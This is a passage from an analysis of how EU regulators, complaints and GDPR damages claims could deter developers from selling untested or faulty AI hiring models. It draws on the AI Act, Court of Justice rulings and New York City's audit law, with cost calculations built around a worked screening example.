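These rates assume that the authority always imposes the highest fine, which is unlikely. If the typical fine is a third of the maximum, the rates triple, and the authority would have to inspect 80% of the smallest company's releases. Other losses would reduce the inspections needed. An authority can order a company to withdraw its product, and the lost profits deter just as a fine does. A claimant may also be able to use a breach of safety rules to help prove that a product was defective.

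Raising the inspection rate is cheap compared with what is at stake. If an inspection costs EUR 50,000, inspecting 27% of releases costs about EUR 13,000 per release on average, while the test brings society an average gain of EUR 760,000.

An authority can find missing assessments with even less work. Developers of most Annex III systems have to register them in an EU database, so the authority can write to each developer and ask for the test report. This would catch every registered developer without one, so a fine of just over EUR 400,000 would be enough to make skipping the assessment unprofitable. Some companies would submit an empty EUR 10,000 test instead, so the authority would still have to inspect some reports in depth. If it inspects 5% of them and always recognises an empty test, the fine has to be EUR 7.8 million. If it recognises only half of the empty tests, the fine has to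 be EUR 15.6 million, which is above the EUR 15 million limit.

National authorities will do most of this work. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions. It also supervises systems that are part of the largest online platforms, which would include Facebook's job advertising. The office has the power to enter business premises, demand access to a system and make a company keep its records. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that obstructs it, and recover the cost of an investigation that finds a breach.

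### Monitoring after release and incident reports

Article 72 requires developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. The Commission must publish guidance on this monitoring, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The European Union dropped an earlier plan for a binding template because it wanted to give developers more flexibility, so the quality of the monitoring, like that of the test, will depend largely on the developer.

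The easiest kind of monitoring looks for sudden changes. If the average score of applicants over 50 falls on the day of a software update, the update is the likely cause. At Equifax, a daily count of customers who had ever been 60 days late on a credit card might well have shown a jump when the faulty code went in. These checks don't require knowing the right answer, but they can't find a fault that was there from the start, like the one in OxRec.

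Finding that kind of fault requires learning what would have happened to people the model rejected. Employers could interview a small random sample of them. Suppose the hiring model rejects 900,000 of a million applicants. Normally 5.6% of those rejections are wrong, and the fault raises this to 7.8%. About 750 interviews would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If employers complete these in the first three months, and the company then repairs the fault, the harm falls from EUR 6 million to EUR 1.5 million.

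At EUR 400 each, the interviews cost EUR 300,000. They aren't worth it for a model that has already been through the pre-release test and would be in use for only a year, because only one such model in 20 still has the fault, and the interviews prevent an average of EUR 180,000 of harm. If the fault would otherwise last three years, they prevent EUR 660,000. This kind of monitoring is therefore best for models that stay in use for a long time or that nobody tested well.

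Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. A serious incident is a fault or event that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. For a hiring model, only the last is likely to apply. A fault that makes the model reject people over 50 probably breaks discrimination law, and the company would then have to report it. But a fault that makes it reject 20,000 people more or less at random may do as much harm without counting as a serious incident. Lawmakers could close this gap by also requiring a report whenever a fault changes the outcome for more than a set number of people.

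The deadline starts only when the developer becomes aware of the incident, and the duty to report arises once it has established a link with its system or a reasonable likelihood of one. A developer that doesn't look for incidents therefore has little to report, so incident reporting has to go together with a duty to monitor. Deployers also have to monitor the system and tell the developer and the authority about serious incidents. A deployer, such as an employer, that spots a strange pattern has much less to lose from reporting it than the developer does.

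Reports also come too late for some victims if the records no longer exist. Developers and deployers have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but the Act doesn't generally require longer. If the hiring fault ran for three years and employers kept only six months of logs, they could identify only about 10,000 of the 60,000 people the model wrongly rejected.

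## Complaining to a regulator

Many authorities that can inspect only a few developers rely on complaints from the public to choose which ones. A complaint is also cheaper than a lawsuit. In the screening example, each victim who sues and wins costs the software company only EUR 300, while one complaint could lead to a fine that reflects the harm to all 20,000. EU law lets rejected applicants complain under the GDPR or the AI Act.

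### A complaint under the GDPR

Under Article 77, anyone who thinks an organisation has broken the GDPR in handling their personal data can complain to a data protection authority, for example in the country where they live or work. They can also ask an association to complain for them. Countries may let associations complain without being asked, and only this option helps people who don't know that anything went wrong.

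Suppose a rejected applicant suspects that the hiring model marked her down for her age. She would normally complain about the employer, which is responsible for the processing. She could argue that her score was inaccurate, or that the employer never carried out a DPIA.

The authority must investigate "to the extent appropriate" and tell her the outcome within a reasonable period. It can demand information from the employer and the software company. If it finds a breach, it can reprimand the employer, order it to change or stop the processing, or fine it up to EUR 20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are half as high for a missing DPIA.

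In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected some authorities' view that a complaint is a kind of petition (European Law Blog, 2024). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that kept records of discharged debts for three years, although the public register deletes them after six months. In its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Court emphasised that national courts must be able to review an authority's binding decisions in full. A complainant can therefore ask a judge to consider the substance of her case if the authority closes it. She can also go to court if she hears nothing for three months.

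Someone who complains to a data protection authority can't insist on a fine. In 2019 a German savings bank told the data protection authority of the state of Hesse that an employee had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without permission. The bank didn't tell the customer. He found out by chance, complained, and sued the authority when it took no action against the bank. According to the EU Court of Justice's press release, *Personal data protection* (2024), an authority that finds a breach doesn't have to impose a fine or use any other corrective power when doing so isn't needed to put things right and enforce the GDPR fully.

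*Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-768/21 Land Hessen* (2024), circulated by the Council of the European Union, states that an authority must act where an order or a fine is appropriate, necessary and proportionate. The authority may decline to act in exceptional cases, for instance where an organisation already had suitable safeguards and ended the breach as soon as it learned of it.

That exception could weaken the incentive to test. A company that repairs a fault on the day the complaint arrives might hope to pay nothing, and it would then have no reason to look for the fault earlier. But in the Court's example, the organisation already had suitable safeguards. An authority could reasonably decide that a developer that never tested its model lacked such safeguards.

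In January 2025 the Court also ruled in an Austrian case, *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v F R*, that an authority can't refuse a complaint as "excessive" merely because the same person has filed several others (see the law firm Matheson's *When Will a Request be Considered Excessive Under the GDPR?*). This protects campaigners who complain often, but also leaves authorities with more cases to handle.

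### A complaint under the AI Act

Article 85 of the AI Act, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces as amended in July 2026, allows a wider range of people and organisations to complain. Anyone with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act can write to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products follow the rules. The complainant doesn't have to be a victim. A trade union, a rival company, or researchers who had compared how the model treats different groups could complain directly about the developer. This suits hidden failures much better than a rule that requires a victim to come forward.

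The authority's duties are much weaker, however. It has to take complaints "into account" and handle them under its own procedures. Article 85 sets no deadline, doesn't require a reply and gives the complainant no right of appeal, so these depend on national law. *Ensuring rights in the age of AI*, a policy paper by Sacchetto and Carrer for two Italian campaign groups, warns that protection will therefore vary from country to country. It recommends a standard procedure modelled on the GDPR, with a proper investigation and a right to appeal.

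| | GDPR, Article 77 | AI Act, Article 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | People whose data is involved, or an association | Any person or organisation |
| Whom a complaint about hiring software concerns | Usually the employer | The developer or the employer |
| What the authority must do | Investigate as appropriate and report the outcome | Take the complaint into account |
| Appeal | Full review by a court | Nothing in Article 85 |
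| Highest fine | EUR 20 million or 4% of turnover | EUR 15 million or 3% of turnover, with a lower limit for smaller companies |

Two other articles could help complainants. Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation from the deployer when a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that significantly affects her. She could learn that a model scored her and what counted in the decision, but not that the model had made the same mistake with 20,000 others. Article 87 extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. This may matter more, because an employee who has seen a bad test result may be the only person who knows about the fault.

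Until the high-risk duties start in December 2027, there will be few rules in the Act that someone complaining about a hiring tool under Article 85 can accuse the developer of breaking.

### How many cases end in a fine, and how long they take

The most widely quoted figure comes from noyb, an Austrian privacy group that files many complaints itself and campaigns for more fines. Its *Data Protection Day* (2025) uses statistics from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, to show that on average 1.3% of the authorities' cases ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023. The rate ranged from 0.03% in the Netherlands to 6.84% in Slovakia, with France at 0.10% and Ireland at 0.26%.

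These cases include investigations that the authorities started themselves, so 1.3% isn't exactly the success rate of complaints. For Spain in 2022, noyb compares 15,128 complaints with 378 fines, or 2.5%. A low rate doesn't prove that authorities are lax, because many of the other complaints may have been unfounded or ended when the company did what the person wanted. But a developer estimating what a fault might cost cares about the rate, whatever the reason for it.

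Some complaints have led to very large fines. By noyb's own count, its litigation accounts for EUR 1.69 billion of the EUR 4.29 billion in fines that authorities imposed up to 2023. Its two biggest cases, both against Meta, had to go to the EDPB before the Irish authority imposed the fines. A group like noyb has lawyers and can pursue a case for years. It can often work out from the outside what a company does with data in general, but it can't see that a scoring model ranks some applicants too low.

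Cases are also slow. Austrian law gives the data protection authority six months to decide, but in noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU*, the group's founder Max Schrems says three years or more is common even for something as simple as an illegal cookie banner. In its evaluation of the GDPR, the EDPB (2023) reported that complaints were becoming more numerous and more complex, legally and technically.

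Cross-border cases take especially long, because the authority in the company's home country leads and the other authorities involved have to agree. In late 2025 the EU adopted a regulation that applies from April 2027 and gives the lead authority 15 months to propose a decision, or 27 months in the most complex cases. Any appeal adds more time.

The time an authority takes to act on a complaint matters because the model stays in use. In the screening example, the fault would harm another 10,000 people if the authority ordered a repair six months after the complaint, and 60,000 if it took three years.

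### What fine would make the company test

A fine will make the software company test only if the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of receiving it exceeds the EUR 2.2 million calculated earlier. For a fine of EUR 15 million, that chance must be about 15%, and it must be higher if the law allows only smaller fines.

| Law and company | Highest fine | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, turnover EUR 50 million, lower limit | EUR 1.5 million | Over 100% |
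| AI Act, turnover EUR 150 million, lower limit | EUR 4.5 million | 49% |
| AI Act, large company with turnover below EUR 500 million | EUR 15 million | 15% |
| AI Act, turnover EUR 2 billion | EUR 60 million | 4% |
| GDPR, turnover up to EUR 500 million | EUR 20 million | 11% |

A developer in the top row won't test even if it is certain to receive the highest fine. The GDPR row overstates the developer's incentive to test, because the employer usually pays the fine. The fine affects the developer only if the employer passes on the cost or stops buying.

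For the chance of a full EUR 15 million fine to reach 15%, the authority would have to investigate the complaint thoroughly half the time, find the fault in half of those investigations, and impose the full amount in 60% of the cases where it finds one. If the company expects to be fined three years later and can earn 8% a year until then, the chance has to be about 18%.

By comparison, 1.3% of cases end in a fine. At that rate, a EUR 15 million fine costs the company EUR 195,000 on average. With the EUR 30,000 it expects to pay in damages, the total is EUR 225,000. This is just enough to make the company spend EUR 200,000 on repairing a known fault, but about a tenth of what would make it look for one.

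Several victims may complain about the same fault, which raises the chance of a fine. Twelve complaints would be nearly enough if each had an independent 1.3% chance of leading to a fine, but an authority that gets 12 complaints about one model will probably investigate once and decide them all the same way.

Actual fines are also far below the maximum. Picart-Cartron (2026), in *AI and Personal Data Regulation*, cites figures from the EDPB's annual report for 2024. Italy imposed 145 fines worth EUR 145 million, an average of EUR 1 million. The average was about EUR 125,000 in Spain and EUR 34,000 in Germany. France imposed 87 fines worth EUR 55 million, but EUR 50 million of that was a single fine on the telecoms company Orange, and the other 86 averaged about EUR 58,000. Most of these cases probably involved less harm than the hiring fault. Still, a developer wouldn't run the test even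 if it were certain to be fined the Italian average.

### Should damages take over from weak fines?

Picart-Cartron, a French legal scholar, argues that damages claims must make up for what the authorities fail to do. The GDPR and the AI Act both require organisations to show that they comply, and he thinks this works only if breaches have consequences. He also thinks a sanction should show other companies where the limits are.

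Picart-Cartron's main example is the procedure that the French authority, the CNIL, has used for simple cases since 2022. One official decides without a hearing and can impose a fine of at most EUR 20,000. The CNIL published only 12 of its 87 sanctions, so in most cases other companies can't learn who broke the law or how the CNIL reasoned. Picart-Cartron accepts that the procedure helps with the growing number of complaints, but he doubts that it deters anybody.

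In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 61.5% of respondents thought that fines against other organisations would influence compliance at their own, which gives some support to his point about secrecy. The survey measured opinions, so it can't show how much companies would really change, but a sanction can't influence other companies if they never hear about it.

He also criticises the French courts for leaving the CNIL wide discretion over what to do with a complaint, even where it reveals a real violation. This is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's demand for full review. But the Court accepted in *Land Hessen* that authorities have discretion over the remedy, so the conflict may be narrower than it seems. A judge can check whether the authority investigated properly and stayed within the limits of its discretion, and still leave the choice of sanction to the authority.

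If a complaint fails to produce a sanction, Picart-Cartron wants victims to use the civil courts. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a person may complain to the authority and sue at the same time. He is especially hopeful about collective actions, which spare each victim the expense of suing and can lead to compensation.

The screening example supports Picart-Cartron's diagnosis better than his remedy. A EUR 20,000 fine would change nothing at the software company, and neither would EUR 30,000 in damages to 100 people. Moving prevention from authorities to courts helps only if somebody pools the claims. He reports that French groups launched just two collective actions over personal data in 2019, against Facebook and Google, and that there has been no public news of either since.

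Regulators also have powers that no claimant has. The Dutch Inspectorate didn't need a victim to investigate OxRec. An authority can employ engineers who know how to test a model, while each claimant would have to hire an expert to recover a EUR 300 loss. It can also order a repair that the company would never make just to avoid the damages it expects to pay. The order would prevent EUR 6 million of harm a year, with or without a fine.

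All this assumes that the complaint reaches the right authority and that the authority uses its powers. Under the plan that Picart-Cartron describes, France would divide enforcement of the AI Act among several bodies. The consumer protection directorate would coordinate, and the CNIL and the broadcasting regulator would each be responsible for certain practices. A job applicant who suspects a problem with a hiring tool would first have to find out which body to write to.

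### New York City's audit law

New York City is the clearest test of what happens when a duty to assess is enforced mainly through complaints. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that employers use to score or rank candidates for jobs or promotion. The employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias by sex and race each year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The penalty for a violation is up to $1,500 a day.

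In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites as if looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The resulting study, *Null Compliance* (2024), covered 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

The researchers couldn't say how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The law applies only if an employer gives the software's output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human's conclusion, and each employer judges this for itself. A missing audit therefore doesn't prove a violation, which is what the study's title refers to. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

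A job applicant is in a worse position than the students. Even if she learns that a tool scored her, she doesn't know how much weight the employer gave the score, so she can't tell whether she has anything to complain about. The study's researchers knew of no complaints when it was published.

An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that employers posted were below 0.8, which US practice treats as a warning sign. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. *Null Compliance* suggests that employers withhold audits because the city can fine them at most $547,500 a year, while a bad result could lead to a discrimination suit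 that costs much more. A duty to publish that nobody enforces works like the voluntary rule in Polinsky and Shavell's model, in which firms publish good results and hide bad ones.

By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found only 44 published audit reports, covering about 2% of the 500 largest US companies.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 hotline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that hotline staff told one caller to take the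 complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post, reports that the department received two complaints in two years and that three of 12 test calls to its hotline reached the right place. If the hotline lost real complaints at the same rate, perfect routing would have raised the total from two to about eight. That is still very few for a city of more than eight million people, so the hotline can't be the main problem.

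The auditors then checked the department's review of 32 companies' published audits. The department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the independence of the companies' auditors and the data used. The department hasn't confirmed these violations. But the 32 companies were presumably among the more conscientious, since they had published an audit, and reviewing published audits doesn't reveal employers that published none. The department had hardly used the city's technology office, which was available to help with technical questions.

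The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It turned down proposals to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, and to fully investigate the problems the auditors had found. It cited limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread violations. But it was unlikely to find such evidence, because it had barely looked and applicants had no way to tell whether a violation had occurred. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), which advises employers, concludes that often only a structured review can detect a violation.

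Experts disagree about whether the city may look for violations on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* describes a law that gives the city no such power, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows it but the department rarely does it. Either way, employers faced little threat. Suppose 1,000 employers used tools that the law covers, and one complaint a year reached the department and led to the highest penalty for a full year of violations. The average cost would be about $550 per employer per year, surely less than the price of an independent audit.

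The AI Act avoids some of these weaknesses. Its duties depend on what a system is for, not on how much weight an employer gives it, and they apply to developers as well as employers. A developer can claim an exemption for some minor uses, but not if the system profiles people, as hiring software that scores applicants does. *Null Compliance* recommends a definition based on purpose and a common place to publish audits. The EU database gives authorities a list of developers to ask, which New York never had.

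### Complaints and inspections

Complaints are a poor signal of a hidden failure even when they arrive. The hiring model wrongly rejects 50,000 applicants a year when it works as intended and 70,000 when it has the fault. If one in 1,000 wrongly rejected applicants complains, the authority receives 50 complaints about a sound model and 70 about a faulty one. The authority could notice that difference if it had last year's count for the same model and the fault came with an update. Otherwise it wouldn't know whether 70 was a lot. Complaints from applicants who deserved their rejection would weaken the signal further.

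Handling complaints also takes staff away from inspections. If each of the 15,128 complaints in Spain in 2022 took one working day at a cost of EUR 400, the total would be about EUR 6 million, enough to pay for about 120 in-depth inspections at the EUR 50,000 assumed earlier. The Court of Justice requires authorities to handle complaints with due diligence, but no ruling requires them to inspect a developer that nobody has complained about, so inspections are easier to cut when money is short.

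*Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI* (Micklitz and Sartor, 2024) argues that authorities need ways to discover problems so that they can investigate on their own initiative, and that AI could help them do so. Complaints can help an authority choose which test reports to examine in depth. The New York auditors also recommended following up discrimination cases and complaints that other agencies had received.

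But an authority shouldn't let complaints decide all its inspections, because a developer whose faults nobody notices would then face no risk of inspection. The earlier threshold of a EUR 8 million fine for a missing test is based on random inspections of 5% of releases. If the authority reserves half of its inspections for models that people have complained about, the chance of inspection for other models falls to about 2.5%. The fine then has to rise to EUR 16 million, which is above the AI Act's EUR 15 million limit for all but the largest companies.

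## Claiming damages under the GDPR

A rejected applicant gets no money from a complaint, even if it succeeds. She has to claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR, which entitles anyone to it who has suffered "material or non-material damage" because somebody broke the regulation. Material damage is financial loss, such as lost wages. Non-material damage is other harm that a court will recognise, such as fear or a damaged reputation.

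The applicant claims against those who handled her data, which for a hiring tool mainly means the employer. The GDPR calls the employer the controller because it decides why and how to process the data. A software company that scores applicants on its own servers for the employer is a processor. It owes damages only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or went against the employer's instructions. If it only sells a program that the employer runs, Article 82 doesn't apply to it. If the employer and the software company are both responsible, the applicant can claim the whole sum from either, and the one that pays can recover the other's share.

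The calculations below assume that employers recover the full cost from the software developer. This may overstate what the developer would pay, because developers' contracts often shift liability to the employer.

### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose the applicant is 53 and the hiring model has a fault that marks down people over 50. She has to show that the employer broke the GDPR, that she suffered damage, and that the breach caused the damage.

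The most obvious breach is of the duty to keep personal data accurate. If somebody swaps two formulas, as happened with OxRec, the resulting score is inaccurate because it differs from the one the model was designed to produce. A score is much less clearly inaccurate if the program works as its makers intended but predicts job performance badly. The applicant might then have to rely on the duty to process data fairly, or bring a separate claim under discrimination law.

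An unfairly scored job applicant's lost wages would count as damage, but if she had only a one-in-twenty chance of the job, she can't prove that she lost any. Non-material damage avoids this problem, because she can be upset about the score whether or not she would have got the job. But people can't be upset about a fault they don't know about, so many victims suffer this kind of damage only once they find out.

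*Judicial Uncertainties and Current Issues in the Compensation of Non-Material Damages*, an article by Arpalı, notes that the Court of Justice has not developed a full doctrine of causation for Article 82, and that national law governs most questions of proof. National courts may not make claims practically impossible or excessively difficult, but this limit still leaves them wide discretion.

If the applicant proves all this, the employer can still avoid liability by showing that it is not "in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. The burden of proof is then on the employer, which has the records or can at least demand them from the software company.

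### The Court of Justice's cases

In 2017 the Austrian postal company, which also sells addresses to advertisers, began to estimate people's political leanings with an algorithm that used social and demographic data. The company inferred that one man had a strong affinity with a certain party. It did not share this with anyone else, but the man had not consented, felt exposed and asked for EUR 1,000. The Austrian courts ordered the company to stop but refused him the money, because Austrian law compensates such feelings only above a threshold of seriousness.

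In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a breach alone gives no right to compensation, so a claimant must show damage and a causal link. But it ruled out any threshold of seriousness, partly because courts would set it at different levels. National law decides the amount, as long as it treats GDPR claims no worse than similar domestic ones. Of all the cases, this one is closest to a hidden model failure, since an algorithm had made a guess about someone without his consent. However, the dispute was about consent, and the accuracy of the guess made no difference.

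The next major case came from Bulgaria, where the media reported in July 2019 that hackers had broken into the tax authority's computers and published data on millions of people. Many of them sued because they feared that someone would misuse the data. According to the Court's press release, *Cybercrime* (2023), that fear can itself be damage. The authority has to prove that its security was adequate, but a successful attack doesn't prove that it was inadequate.

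If courts applied the same rule to accuracy, an employer would have to prove that it had taken suitable steps to check the scores, and would presumably ask the developer for test results. The Bulgarian ruling concerned security, which has its own article in the GDPR. But Arpalı argues that controllers' general duty to be able to show compliance has a similar effect on all the core principles, including accuracy. German courts have already made defendants give detailed answers about facts that a claimant could not know, such as the date of a leak. Arpalı would limit this requirement to specific questions and would not let it become a presumption that the claimant suffered damage.

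A week after the Bulgarian ruling, the Court decided *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein*. The claimant worked for a German medical service that reports on whether people are fit for work, and the service had written such a report on him. According to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss data law site, he learned of the report from his doctor and had a colleague in the IT department photograph it. He argued that another service should have written the report, so that his colleagues could not see his health data.

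According to the law firm Houthoff's *Article 82 GDPR* (2024), the Court held that a controller is liable only if it is at fault, but that courts must presume fault unless the controller disproves it. *One two three fault CJEU rules on civil liability requirements* notes that this is hard to reconcile with two rulings from the week before, which required only a breach, damage and a causal link. In economic terms, this is a negligence rule with the burden of proof reversed. It suits hidden failures better than ordinary negligence because victims can rarely find out what tests a developer ran.

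In 2018 a German lawyer told juris, the operator of a legal database, to stop sending him advertising other than newsletters. He received three more leaflets in 2019, and juris blamed an employee who had not followed instructions. In *GP v juris GmbH* (2024), the Court held that a controller can't escape liability merely by blaming its staff. By the same reasoning, a controller can't escape liability merely by blaming an engineer who swapped two formulas against instructions.

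Freshfields, which seems to have acted for juris, reports in *Following CJEU guidance on Article 82 GDPR, German court rejects claim* (2026) that a German appeal court dismissed the lawyer's claim in March 2026. His name and business address were already public, and he had said that he did not fear misuse by the printer or the post office. The court held that people lose control of their data when it might realistically spread without limit, and that a breach between two parties who already deal with each other is not enough.

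That reading would weaken the 53-year-old applicant's claim. She sent her application to the employer herself, and the fault only caused the employer to misjudge it. Unless her data also went to someone who should not have had it, she would have to prove some other damage, such as distress at the rejection.

The Court made that easier in September 2025. An employee of Quirin Privatbank, a German bank, had mistakenly told an outsider what salary a job applicant wanted. A first court awarded the applicant EUR 1,000, but an appeal court reversed the award because he had not shown any specific harm. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies injunctive relief and non-material damages under the GDPR* (2025), the Court of Justice held that "negative feelings" such as fear or annoyance can count as damage if the claimant proves that he has them and that the breach caused them. An injunction against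 a repeat of the breach doesn't reduce the award.

### Claims that the claimant provokes

The most recent of the major rulings concerns a man who seems to claim damages under Article 82 as a business. In March 2023 he signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run German optician, and thirteen days later he asked for a copy of his data. The optician refused, and he demanded at least EUR 1,000 in compensation. Brillen Rottler replied that, according to press reports and lawyers' newsletters, he did this to many companies.

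In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the Court held that a company can refuse even a person's first request for their data if the company proves that they made the request only to create grounds for a claim. A national court should consider whether the person had to provide the data, why they did so, how soon afterwards they requested it and how they behaved. It can also consider evidence that the person has sent many such requests to others, but only together with other evidence.

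The Court also confirmed that damage can include losing control of one's data, or not knowing whether a company has processed it, as long as claimants prove they actually suffered this. Claimants get no compensation if their own conduct was the main cause of the damage. Provoked claims are also a poor deterrent because they punish a company for answering an email slowly, so it spends money on answering emails and gains no additional reason to test its model.

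### How much German courts award

Germany's Federal Court of Justice has gone further than most courts in helping claimants. In one case, strangers had entered random digits into Facebook's contact-finding tool to learn which phone numbers belonged to which accounts. In April 2021, data on about 533 million users from 106 countries appeared online. A court in Bonn awarded one of these users EUR 250, according to Compliance's *BGH senkt Hürden für Schadensersatz bei Datenleck* (2024).

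In November 2024 the Federal Court held that losing control of the data was itself damage, even if nobody had misused it, and suggested an award of EUR 100. Courts should consider how sensitive the data is, how far it has spread, whether the victim can regain control and how the leak has affected the victim mentally. Claimants can use standard wording if it still shows how the leak affected them, which makes each claim cheaper. DLA Piper infers from the court's reasoning that awards below EUR 100 are possible, though probably not below EUR 10.

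In November 2025, the Federal Court applied the same approach to a music streaming service after hackers had offered its users' data for sale. The data came from a contractor that had promised to delete it but moved it to a test system instead. Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026) explains that the streaming service was at fault because it had accepted the promise without later asking for confirmation of the deletion. It also explains that earlier leaks of the same email address could lower the award but not defeat the claim.

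An employer that accepts a developer's word that a hiring model works is in a similar position. If courts treated the two alike, employers would have a reason to ask for proof of testing before they buy. The analogy is weak, though, because the GDPR has specific rules on supervising contractors that handle data and none on checking a model that the employer runs itself.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Federal Court has understood the Court of Justice correctly. Clyde & Co, writing from the defendants' side, argues that losing control can cause damage but is not damage in itself, and that the Federal Court should have referred the question. It relies on several language versions of the Quirin judgment, in which a loss of control "causes" the damage. According to Allnutt and Becker (2026), in *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU*, the Federal Court's answer is that if the damage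 is neither the loss of control nor any noticeable consequence of it, nobody can say what it is. Allnutt and Becker think *Brillen Rottler* supports the Federal Court.

A court in Erfurt had referred the question to the Court of Justice, but the reference was withdrawn in February 2026. Lower German courts don't have to follow the Federal Court in other cases, and a court in Bremen has already declined to, in a case where the claimant asserted a loss of control without explaining what it consisted of. Arpalı worries that courts could bring back the seriousness threshold in this way, by demanding more detailed proof of harm than victims can supply when the defendant holds the relevant facts.

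### Why the award can't be raised to deter

The economic argument for higher awards is that they make up for the claims nobody brings. In the screening example, that would take a multiplier of 200. Article 82 doesn't allow any multiplier, because the Court held in *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein* and again in *GP v juris GmbH* that compensation must cover the whole damage and no more.

The Court therefore excludes from damages almost every factor that matters for a fine. A national court can't increase an award because the breach was serious, because the controller broke several rules against the same person, or because the controller was badly at fault. For minor damage, a national court may award a nominal sum if that sum makes good the damage, according to JD Supra's account of the 2024 case *Scalable Capital*. The Court has also accepted that an apology can be enough, where national law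 provides for one and it fully repairs the harm.

Suppose the software company found the hiring fault before release and sold the model anyway, while a rival sold a similar model after a careless test. If both are liable, each of their victims receives the same amount. But in the earlier calculation, where victims sued one by one, the company had no financial reason to repair a known fault unless the award was almost seven times the loss.

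There are good arguments for the Court's position. A victim who lost EUR 300 has no better claim to EUR 60,000 than the regulator has, and awards of that size would attract many more claimants like the newsletter subscriber. The GDPR leaves punishment to fines, which can take account of intent and the number of people affected. However, compensation stays small because fines are supposed to provide the deterrence, and only about 1.3% of the authorities' cases end in a fine.

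In *Österreichische Post* the Court observed that the right to claim compensation is "likely to discourage the reoccurrence of unlawful conduct", and it has repeated this since. It seems to regard deterrence as a welcome side effect that must not influence the amount awarded.

If known flaws lead to higher awards, a developer has a reason not to look for them, worth EUR 34,000 per release in the screening example. Article 82 removes that reason, because fault doesn't affect the amount of damages and so knowing about a flaw doesn't raise the award. The test report could still help a claimant prove the breach or prevent the employer from disproving fault, so the developer would still care what the test finds.

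### The screening example at EUR 100 per person

Suppose that victims of the hiring fault can't prove that they lost a job, and each one who sues and wins receives EUR 100 for distress. If 100 of them win, as before, the total is EUR 10,000. Even if all 20,000 win, the total is EUR 2 million, which is below the EUR 2.2 million at which the test pays for itself, so the company would not test.

The presumption of fault could change this slightly. The EUR 2.2 million figure assumes that the company also pays when its test misses the fault. If a well-documented test showed that the company was not at fault, it would owe nothing for the faults the test missed. If every victim claimed, testing and repairing would then cost an average of EUR 440,000 per release and skipping the test would cost EUR 500,000, so the company would test. But 17,600 of the 20,000 victims would have to win, which is very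 unlikely when most of them don't know that anything happened.

The company could owe much more if it processed the data of all 1,000,000 applicants unlawfully, because all of them could then try to claim, including those the model scored correctly. At EUR 100 each, the total would be EUR 100 million. Whether this gives the company a reason to test the model depends on why the processing was unlawful.

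| Reason for the claim | Possible claimants | Successful claims of EUR 100 needed before testing pays |
|---|---|---|
| The fault gave the claimant a wrong score | 20,000 | 22,000, more than there are victims |
| The fault made the scoring of every applicant unlawful | 1,000,000 | 22,000, or 2.2% of applicants |
| Nobody carried out a required test, whether or not the model has a fault | 1,000,000 | 4,000, or 0.4% of applicants |
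| The employer had no legal basis for using the data | 1,000,000 | None would be enough, because a test doesn't change the bill |

The third row needs the fewest claims because the company would owe damages for every release it didn't test, while a fault occurs in only one release in four. If 5% of applicants learned of the missing test and one in ten of those claimed successfully, the company would owe EUR 500,000, more than the EUR 400,000 cost of the test. At the same rates, a claim based on the fault alone would lead the company to repair a fault it knew about but not to look for one.

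The outcome in this row is also the hardest to obtain in court. The applicant would have to show that a missing test had harmed her even though her score was correct, and few courts would accept that. The company could also end its liability by running a test that checks nothing of substance.

Mass claims are most realistic in the last row, since if a company shares a million applications without a legal basis, a million people can plausibly say they lost control of their data. The threat of such claims would make the company careful about contracts, consent and security, but a hiring model can meet all the requirements for lawful data sharing and still reject good applicants over 50.

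### Access to data and explanations

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask a company whether it is processing their data and, if so, get a free copy, normally within a month. In *Brillen Rottler*, the Court explained that the right exists so that people can check whether the processing is lawful, have their data corrected or deleted, and sue if they have suffered damage. A rejected job applicant could use it to learn that a model scored her and what the score was, unless the employer has already deleted her file.

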